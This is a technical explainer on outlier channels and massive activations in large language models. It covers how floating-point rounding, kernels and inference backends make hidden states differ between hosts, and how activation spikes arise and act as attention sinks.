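# Outlier activation channels and differences in hidden states between inference backends for large language models

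## Hidden states, number formats and inference backends

A large language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer to predict what comes next. A few positions in the list, called outlier channels, hold values hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times larger than the rest, which makes low-precision arithmetic difficult. The same trained weights can also produce different hidden states, text and test scores when the software, chip or number format changes. Whether outlier channels explain these differences depends on how the model computes and how computers round numbers.

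### One token through a decoder

Nearly all current language models share one design, the decoder-only transformer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes it for the Llama family, whose design choices influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector of numbers, which is the token's first hidden state. Each coordinate of the vector is called a channel, and a model with seven or eight billion weights typically has about four thousand channels.

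The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, or 64 blocks. The attention block mixes information between positions by computing, for each token, weighted averages over that token and the ones before it, with weights that sum to one. The feed-forward block works on each token separately, expanding the vector to three or four times its width and then compressing it again. Both blocks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, in which every output number is a sum of thousands of products.

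Every block changes the hidden state in the same way:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

Here $H_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$, and $F_i$ is what that block computes. The block receives a normalised copy of $H_i$, and the model adds the block's output to the un-normalised $H_i$. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the block outputs so far, and this sum is usually called the residual stream. Sun and colleagues point out that a very large value that an early block adds to one channel stays in the stream until a later block adds a similar value of opposite sign.

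RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation, keeps the inputs to each block at a steady size. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper version of an older method that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ channels, channel $k$ comes out as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_k = g_k\,\frac{h_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}} = g_k\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

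where $g_k$ is a learned gain and $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the vector in the geometric sense, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Constants aside, RMSNorm divides every channel by the length of the whole vector. Multiply the entire hidden state by ten and the output stays the same. Make just one channel enormous, though, and all the others shrink, because they share a denominator with it. Take 4,096 channels that all hold 1, with every gain set to 1: the length is 64, and each channel comes out as 1. Now raise one of them to 1,000. The length jumps to about 1,002, the big channel comes out near 64, and each of the other 4,095 comes out at about 0.064.

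After the last block, the model applies a final RMSNorm and multiplies the result by a matrix with a column for every token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each token that could come next. The simplest way to turn logits into text is greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token at every step, written as $y_t = \arg\max_v z_t(v)$ in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The system appends that token to the text and starts again from the longer text.

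*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same input and weights, although in theory it shouldn't, because it involves no random sampling. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. If the top two logits are 21.30 and 21.29, a change of 0.02 in one of them can change which token is picked, and the text differs from there on. The gap between the two highest logits is called the logit margin.

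### How computers round

The algebra above assumes exact numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, a form of scientific notation in base two. Each number has one bit for the sign, a few bits for an exponent that sets the magnitude, and the remaining bits for a mantissa (or fraction) that holds the significant digits. In an example from an NVIDIA white paper, −192 equals −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5, so the computer stores a minus sign, the exponent 7 and the fraction 0.5.

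The three formats that matter most here are fp32, bf16 and fp16. The most precise is fp32, which uses 32 bits per number, while the other two use 16. bf16 is fp32 with the last sixteen bits of the mantissa removed, so it has almost the same range but far fewer significant digits. Compared with bf16, fp16 has three more mantissa bits and three fewer exponent bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing near 1,000 | Spacing near 50,000 |
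|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 0.00006 | 0.004 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 4 | 256 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 0.5 | 32 |

The spacing between adjacent representable numbers doubles at every power of two, because the number of mantissa bits is fixed. In bf16, a channel that holds 1,000 can change only in steps of 4. If a block adds 1.5 to that channel and the model stores the result in bf16, the channel still holds 1,000. The same 1.5 added to a channel that holds 1 gives exactly 2.5. But relative to the value, the spacing is roughly constant, at between 0.4% and 0.8% in bf16 and an eighth of that in fp16.

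Because fp16 has a small exponent, it can also overflow. A result too far above 65,504 becomes infinity, which later operations can then turn into "not a number". In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in fp16. The residual stream overflowed, and every logit was "not a number" on every dataset and at every batch size.

### Why the order of addition matters

Every floating-point addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1.0. In bf16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, and the halfway point between them is about 1.0039. When a and b are added first, their sum is 0.0043, and adding c gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. When b and c are added first, their sum is 1.0027, which rounds down to 1, and adding a gives 1.0016, which also rounds down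 to 1.

In fp32 both orders give the same sum for these three numbers, but that is due to luck as much as precision. Yuan and colleagues found that with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits of the sum in fp32 too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true total is zero: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. They added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

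These differences can arise without any chip making a mistake. NVIDIA shows three ways to compute the dot product of two four-number vectors; dot products are the basic step of matrix multiplication. The first method multiplies and adds in a simple loop. The second uses a fused multiply-add, an instruction that rounds once for each multiply-and-add pair instead of twice. The third computes the dot product of each half of the vectors separately and then adds the two results. All three methods follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Machines that use the same method get identical bits, but changing the method may change the result.

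Even the number of roundings can change a result. In NVIDIA's example, computing 1.0008² − 1 to five significant digits gives 0.0016006 with a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once, and 0.0016000 when the multiplication and subtraction each round separately. The exact answer is 0.00160064.

### Kernels, backends and hosts

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the processor. An operation usually has several kernels, which can add the same numbers in different orders. The software that calls them chooses among them for speed.

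The fastest way to multiply matrices on a GPU depends partly on the batch size, the number of user requests a serving system processes together, which rises and falls with demand. As Thinking Machines explain, the standard method gives each core one tile of the output and has that core compute the whole sum for every number in the tile. A small output doesn't have enough tiles for all the cores. For example, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, occupies only 64 cores and leaves much of a modern GPU idle. It is then faster to use split-K, in which several cores each compute part of every sum and the parts are combined at the end. This changes the order of addition, even though the inputs are the same. Small batches may also call for a different instruction on the tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix units, and each such instruction can have its own internal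 order of addition. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

Libraries often make this choice automatically. *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for NVIDIA's matrix library, describes heuristics that can select a split sum when the summed dimension is large compared with the other two. The library also uses tensor cores wherever it estimates that they would be fastest. NVIDIA guarantees identical bits from run to run only within one version of its toolkit and on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores. The guarantee does not hold when several streams of work run at once, unless the programmer takes precautions. NVIDIA warns separately that the layout of the matrices in memory and the number of threads can also change the bits. Other kinds of processor are affected too, and Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* tells users of Intel's mathematics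 library that they may see slightly different results from one run to the next for the same reason.

A backend is the software that loads a trained model and generates text with it. The best-known backends include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Hugging Face Transformers, which researchers often treat as the reference. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 backends in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. Backends differ in their kernels, how they reuse earlier computation and their default settings for processing logits. Differences caused by these defaults need to be treated separately from those caused by rounding, because two backends that adjust the logits differently can produce different text even in exact arithmetic.

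A host is one combination of hardware, backend, number format and settings. The definition includes the number format because the published weights don't fix it. Du and colleagues note that the same checkpoint may run in bf16 on one machine and fp16 on another, depending on library defaults, configuration flags or an operator's choice. The definition also includes settings. Yuan and colleagues used a single backend, vLLM, but ran it on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs at a time, and at three batch sizes, which makes twelve hosts for each number format.

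### Three separate claims

It is now possible to separate three claims about outliers and hosts:

- Outlier channels make quantisation hard, where quantisation means rounding weights or activations to a coarse grid.
- Hosts that run the same weights produce different hidden states.
- Outlier channels are a cause of that difference.

Claims about quantisation, about differences between hosts, and about whether outliers cause those differences each need their own evidence. A researcher can test the claim about quantisation with one model on one machine, by rounding the model's activations and measuring the damage. Showing that two hosts produce different hidden states only requires feeding them the same text and comparing the vectors, without looking at individual channels. Showing that outliers cause the differences also requires changing the outliers. The natural test is to keep the same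 pair of hosts, shrink or remove the outliers, and see whether the differences shrink too.

Arithmetic alone doesn't settle the causal claim. In bf16, the step between adjacent values is 4 at 1,000, which is 512 times the step at 1, so two hosts that round a channel holding 1,000 differently will have a large absolute difference. That channel also accounts for most of the vector's length, and RMSNorm passes any error in the length on to every other channel. But one step of 4 changes the length, and therefore the other channels, by only about 0.4%, which is no more than an ordinary bf16 rounding step would change them.

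## What outlier channels are and how large they get

Researchers have measured peak hidden-state values from about 40 in one published model to nearly 700,000 in another, but these figures mix outlier channels with massive activations. The hidden states for a text can be laid out as a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel. An outlier channel is a column whose values are large in nearly every row. A massive activation is a single cell with an extreme value, usually at the first token of the text or at a token with little meaning, such as a full stop. A token with a massive activation is called a spike token.

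Names vary between papers. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) calls the columns systematic outliers and the cells massive outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the columns residual sinks. Outliers of one kind can occur without the other. Qiu and colleagues found no value above 38.5 in the residual stream of Qwen3-Next, so the model has no massive activations, but its channel 1572 was larger than every other channel across tokens.

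### Outlier channels and the change near 6.7 billion parameters

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, researchers had found outlier channels in BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model, by 2021. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) then showed how these channels spread as models grow. They wanted to run large models with 8-bit integers, but existing methods failed above a certain size. To find out why, they counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. They chose 6 because, in their experiments, the 8-bit model stopped getting worse once they kept every channel with a value that large in 16-bit precision. They set the other two thresholds so that only one channel in their smallest model would qualify.

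They applied the rule to ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers rose from 35% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels. In the most common of these channels, half the values lay between −44 and −35, while values in ordinary channels usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

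The evidence that the change happens is stronger than the evidence that it is sudden. The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the 6.7-billion one is from Meta, so the two differ in training recipe as well as size. Meta's next smaller model, with 2.7 billion parameters, has outliers in 52% of its layers, fewer than the 64% in its 1.3-billion-parameter model. When Dettmers and colleagues ordered the models by perplexity instead of size, the jump became a smooth rise. A better-trained model might therefore reach the same state with fewer parameters.

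Outlier channels don't seem to be a software fault, since the ten models came from three training frameworks and Dettmers and colleagues analysed them in two inference frameworks. Nearly all the channels kept the same sign from token to token. Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, saw something similar in a one-billion-parameter model they trained. Values in an ordinary channel formed a bell curve around zero, while values in an outlier channel centred on a number far from zero. An outlier channel is thus closer to a large constant offset than to an amplified signal.

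### Massive activations

Two years after *LLM.int8()*, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described much larger and rarer values. It defined a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. LLaMA2-70B had values above 15,000.

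LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations at a time, in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at words such as "and" and "of". *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their emergence in six models to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward block.

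The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, the model performed as before. Setting them to zero changed at most four numbers in one layer, but reduced the model's mean accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Tokens with massive activations also attract most of the attention in later layers, which makes them attention sinks.

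Sun, Chen and colleagues then applied the rule from *LLM.int8()* to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. It picked out 10 outlier channels in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them held a massive activation. This separation doesn't hold in every model. Qiu and colleagues found that channel 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first token.

The value of 40 from Dettmers and colleagues and the massive activation of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B are not directly comparable, because they were measured at different places in the model. Dettmers and colleagues looked at the inputs to matrix multiplications, most of which have already been normalised, while Sun, Chen and colleagues looked at the residual stream before normalisation. RMSNorm caps every channel at $\sqrt{d}$ times its gain, or 64 for 4,096 channels and a gain of 1, however large the value was in the residual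 stream.

### What each definition misses

The rule from *LLM.int8()* misses massive activations because it requires a channel to have large values at 6% of positions. That is 123 tokens in a text of 2,048, and a massive activation usually occupies only a handful. The rule's fixed threshold of 6 is also suitable only if ordinary values are roughly the same size everywhere. Nrusimha and colleagues wanted to compare layers, so they used a relative rule and counted a channel as an outlier if its average magnitude was more than six times the average for all the inputs to that layer. But averaging hides rare spikes. A channel that holds 2,600 at one token out of 4,096, and 0.2 at all the others, has an average magnitude of only 0.83. If the layer's average is 0.3, the channel would need more than 1.8 to count.

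Another common rule measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. Pierro and Abreu (2024), in *Mamba-PTQ*, count a channel as an outlier if its largest magnitude lies more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean. This threshold differs from the fixed magnitude of 6 in *LLM.int8()*. Pierro and Abreu found outlier channels in Mamba, a family of language models that uses recurrent layers instead of attention, so these channels are not limited to transformers. Outliers made up less than 1% of the channels in the inputs to the three largest matrix multiplications.

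Because this rule uses each channel's maximum, an extreme value at one token is enough to qualify a channel, and the rule doesn't distinguish such a channel from one that is large across many tokens. Large outliers can also hide smaller ones, since they inflate the standard deviation. Suppose one channel out of 4,096 holds 10,000 and the rest hold about 1. The standard deviation is then about 156 and the threshold about 940, so a second channel at 900 would not count, even though it is about 900 times larger than the rest.

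Unlike the rule from *LLM.int8()*, the criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues ignores everything below 100, including channel 1572 in Qwen3-Next. It also picks out some values that a model does not need. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the criterion to a wider range of models and set the massive activations to zero in each. On one set of Wikipedia articles, this raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 6.88 to 172, but that of Gemma-3-12B only from 5.49 to 5.52. The paper found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

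Kurtosis avoids thresholds altogether. It measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and for the $d$ channels of one token it is

$$\text{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}(h_k-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}(h_k-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the channels. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is whatever remains after subtracting 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why 3 is the natural baseline. Blocks read from the residual stream and write to it through matrix multiplications. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model with different coordinates. If the model had no preferred coordinates, the channels at one token would look like random draws from a normal distribution. In their model, which had 200 million parameters,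 the kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation of the same values it was almost exactly 3, so the large values really did line up with individual channels.

Kurtosis doesn't identify the channel, though, or show whether the same channel is large at the next token. It is also a poor measure of how large an outlier is, because its maximum is roughly the number of channels. With 4,096 channels and ordinary values of about 1, a single value of 1,000 gives a kurtosis of about 4,060, and a value of 100,000 gives about 4,090.

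### A survey of 27 open checkpoints

Most of these findings come from models released before 2025. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) measures 27 newer checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from eight model families. The main analysis covers 24 of them, and the other three are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, which were trained further to follow instructions.

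Every model processed the same 5,000 samples of web text, code, mathematics, reference works and other material, using its own tokeniser. The samples averaged about 3,900 tokens, or roughly 19.5 million in total. During each run, the researchers recorded six kinds of tensor (arrays of numbers inside the model): the embeddings, the hidden states after each layer, the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs, the inputs to the gates inside the feed-forward blocks, and the output of the final normalisation. Their main statistic is the largest magnitude in any of these tensors.

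A maximum can depend on one odd sample, so the scan was repeated on random subsets for four of the models. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the peak across repeats was at most 10.1% of its mean. Peaks differ far more between models, by a factor of up to about 5,700.

Chen and colleagues also checked each model against the criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues, and counted 20 of the 24 main checkpoints as meeting it. They compared each peak with the median magnitude of the channels at the same token. Five of the models show the range:

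| Model | Peak value | Median at the same token | Ratio | Counted as meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,300 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | about 5,600 | yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | about 59 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | about 570 | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | about 280 | no |

The count of 20 includes Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, whose published ratios of 59 and 742 are too low to meet the criterion. Based on the published ratios alone, 18 models meet it. The published peak comes from a single representative layer, and the value that met the criterion may have been at another token.

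Chen and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail the criterion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the peak is large, but the other channels at that token are also large, so it doesn't stand out enough. In Qwen3.5-0.8B (122), Qwen3.5-9B (956) and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (132), the peak is small. But all three peaks are above the size threshold of 100, so strictly speaking these models also fail on the ratio.

Whether Qwen2.5-1.5B fails may depend on how the median is calculated. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared each value with the median of the whole hidden state, across all tokens, rather than the median of its own token. Chen and colleagues report that the top 10% of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B exceed 1.37. This threshold is far below 13.9, so it presumably covers many tokens. If so, the median over all tokens is below 1.37, the peak is at least 5,800 times that median, and the model would pass.

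The largest value was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 checkpoints. In gpt-oss-20b it was in a feed-forward output, and in Qwen3.5-0.8B it was in the output of the final normalisation. For gpt-oss-20b, Chen and colleagues report a peak of 43,008 against a median of 5.94. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues, who found no massive activations in gpt-oss and attribute this to a learned substitute for attention sinks in the model's design. The gpt-oss models come in two sizes, and the two groups used different texts, but neither paper shows which difference explains the conflict.

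### How the peaks vary between models and across depth

Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same trend for Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Gemma 2 is an exception in the survey because its 9B model has a lower peak (1,656) than its 2B model. Its 27B model peaks at 157,696.

Differences between families and generations are much larger. Among Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the peak rose from 13,248 in Qwen2.5 to 17,664 in Qwen3, then fell to 956 in Qwen3.5. Peaks across the Qwen3.5 models range from about a hundred to the low thousands, while Gemma-3-27B-it peaks at 696,320, more than ten times the largest number fp16 can hold. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of a new model's peak.

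Chen and colleagues also compared dense models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1,512, which is 23.4 times lower than the dense Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaked 14.0 times lower than the dense Qwen3.5-27B. Both pairs are from the Qwen family, and the models in each pair may differ in training as well as design. Other mixture-of-experts models, including gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral-8x7B, have large peaks. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, so splitting the feed-forward block into experts evidently doesn't keep activations small by itself.

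Training had smaller effects. Ling-mini's peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens of training to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Instruction tuning lowered Qwen2.5-32B's peak from 30,848 to 22,144, mostly by reducing the values in late layers, but it left the 1.5B model's peak unchanged.

Chen and colleagues see two patterns in how the peak changes with depth. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss-20b, it jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high. LLaMA2-7B follows the same pattern. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that its massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the peak instead grows gradually and often reaches its maximum in a late layer. A jump means that very few blocks write the large value into the residual stream, while gradual growth means that many blocks add to it. Chen and colleagues sorted the curves by eye, so the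 boundary between the patterns is imprecise.

The survey doesn't show why the families differ, because Chen and colleagues compared finished models whose training data, normalisation and design all differ, and they don't propose a cause. Their texts had at most 4,096 tokens, so longer texts could produce higher peaks. They recorded maxima, so the survey doesn't show how many channels are large at nearly every token.

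The paper also doesn't show whether the peaks change from one host to another, and it doesn't give the number format or library versions for each run. All the published peaks are values that bf16 can represent, which suggests that the models ran in that format. Near 696,320, bf16 values are 4,096 apart, so 696,320 plus 1,000 rounds back to 696,320.

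## How outlier channels arise and what they do

One or two blocks near the start of the network write massive activations into the residual stream at a few tokens, and late blocks erase them. Persistent outlier channels, which are large at nearly every token, seem instead to come from the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, although models also use them.

### How a spike enters and leaves the residual stream

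Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest channels across the blocks of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The values jump in an early block, stay level through most of the network and collapse near the end. The paper calls the blocks that produce the jump step-up blocks and the blocks that reverse it step-down blocks. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 is the step-up block and block 62 is the step-down block. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 is the step-up block, and blocks 70 and 72 are the step-down blocks.

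The residual stream is a running sum, so the spike persists through the intermediate blocks without any of them having to maintain it. These blocks also write to the spike channels, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. The step-down blocks then cancel the spike. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA3.1-8B, where channel 788 at the first token averages −300.5 in the early layers and +299.75 in the last.

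*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the spike to a single layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. This account fits models whose peak rises suddenly, but it doesn't obviously fit Gemma or Qwen3.5, where the survey of 27 checkpoints found gradual growth.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The step-up block in Llama 2 7B is a feed-forward block of a type called SwiGLU, which computes

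$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised hidden state, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. The block computes two long intermediate vectors from the same input, multiplies them pair by pair, and mixes the products into the output channels.

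The multiplication is what makes large outputs possible. Suppose that SiLU passes its input through unchanged, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues found to be nearly true for spike tokens in Llama 2 7B. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $w_{ki}$ be the weight that carries product $i$ to output channel $k$. Then

$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i^\top x)(u_i^\top x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

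Each output channel is therefore a quadratic function of the input. Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, which is $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with its own strength (eigenvalue). In most channels no eigenvalue stands out. In the spike channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so its direction $s$ decides almost everything:

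$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. The last step holds because RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$ once its gains are folded into the weight matrices. (The published formula has $\sqrt d$ and an unsquared cosine, which looks like a misprint.)

Spikes occupy so few channels because very few output channels have a matrix with such a large eigenvalue, and in Llama 2 7B they have one only in the step-up and step-down blocks. The spike channels keep fixed ratios because they share nearly the same direction $s$. The factor $(s^\top x)^2$ is therefore common to all of them, and the ratio between two channels is the ratio of their eigenvalues. The four massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B fit this well, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477.

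Few tokens spike because few point along $s$. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096, so a perfectly aligned token produces about 4,096 times the output of a random one.

Mao and colleagues checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found it approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B, where SiLU's input and output have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity is 0.23, and the output's norm is 16% of the input's.

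Their own explanation keeps the quadratic growth but drops the assumption. As the value $x$ in one channel of the block's input grows, SiLU lets through the intermediate units whose gate weight for that channel is positive and shuts off the rest. For each unit that stays open, both factors of its output grow in proportion to $x$, so their product grows as $x^2$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is channel 894, which held 8.81 at a spike token while every other channel stayed below 2. One intermediate unit dominates the result, and the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ that carries its output already has the shape of a massive activation.

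Mao and colleagues tested this by feeding the block random vectors. A spike appeared when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. In a second test, they overwrote channel 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token drew in the next block. The token normally drew 89%, and it still drew about 89% at every setting down to −2.5, including zero. The share dropped to 46% only at −7.5 and below. If the spike needed a high value in channel 894, and the attention needed the spike, setting the channel to zero should have disrupted both. Either other channels can also trigger the spike, or the attention doesn't depend on it.

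### Why the first token spikes

Almost any token becomes a spike token when it comes first in the sequence. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 spiked. Few spiked in later positions.

This happens because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so all its attention weights equal one and the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Training has shaped this map to turn nearly every token towards $s$. Most of the exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings have hardly moved from their starting values, probably because these characters seldom appeared in training.

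Full stops and line breaks develop outlier activations in a similar way. Their embeddings align with the gains of the early RMSNorms, so they are unusually large after normalisation and attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token must. Shi and colleagues found that gains also matter in the step-up layer. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's values fall on channels with large gains, so the feed-forward block receives a larger vector for that token than for the others.

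### How a spike becomes an attention sink

RMSNorm rescales the spike before the next attention block receives it. Using the same four values from LLaMA2-7B, suppose one token has 2,622 and 1,547 in the two spike channels and another has 802 and 477. With 4,096 channels and gains of 1, RMSNorm changes these values to about 55.1 and 32.5 in the first token and 55.0 and 32.7 in the second. An ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004 in the first token and 0.014 in the second. Although the tokens have different meanings and very different spikes, they become almost the same vector, with two large entries and the rest close to zero.

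Each head in an attention block turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The weight one token gives another depends on how well its query matches the other's key, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A spike token's vector has only a few large entries, so its key is a mixture of a few rows of the key matrix and is nearly the same in every prompt. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to one another's keys, so the spike token draws most of the attention.

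An attention head's weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is useful to it. The head can put the excess weight on a sink token, which adds little to the output because sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, as Qiu and colleagues note from earlier work. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, so they suggest that sinks help a head ignore distant text.

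Weakening the attention sink doesn't necessarily hurt performance. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the high-gain channels in the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the sink weakened and scores on five tests rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

In ordinary models, spikes and sinks occur at the same tokens. To find out whether one requires the other, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, and changed one part of the recipe at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink.

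| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm on the output, and input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
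| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Feed-forward blocks replaced by attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel can't shrink the others. The model trained with it had small activations but more sinks than the baseline, so sinks can form without spikes. The model trained only on later positions had a spike ten times larger than the baseline's but far fewer sinks, which means a large spike doesn't guarantee a sink.

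Spikes can arise without the quadratic amplifier. The model in the last row had no feed-forward blocks and still developed activations above 600, although they built up over many layers. SwiGLU makes spikes larger and more abrupt.

Gates had the clearest effect on both the sink ratio and the largest activation. A gate multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor between zero and one. When the factor depends on the current hidden state, the model can reduce a head's output directly. Gates whose factor did not depend on the input left the sink ratio above 40% and the largest activation near 1,900. This supports the view that models use sinks as a makeshift gate.

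### Persistent outlier channels and the Adam optimiser

Massive activations occur in particular channels because particular rows of $W_{\text{down}}$ produce them. The algebra of the transformer gives no reason for training to favour particular coordinates.

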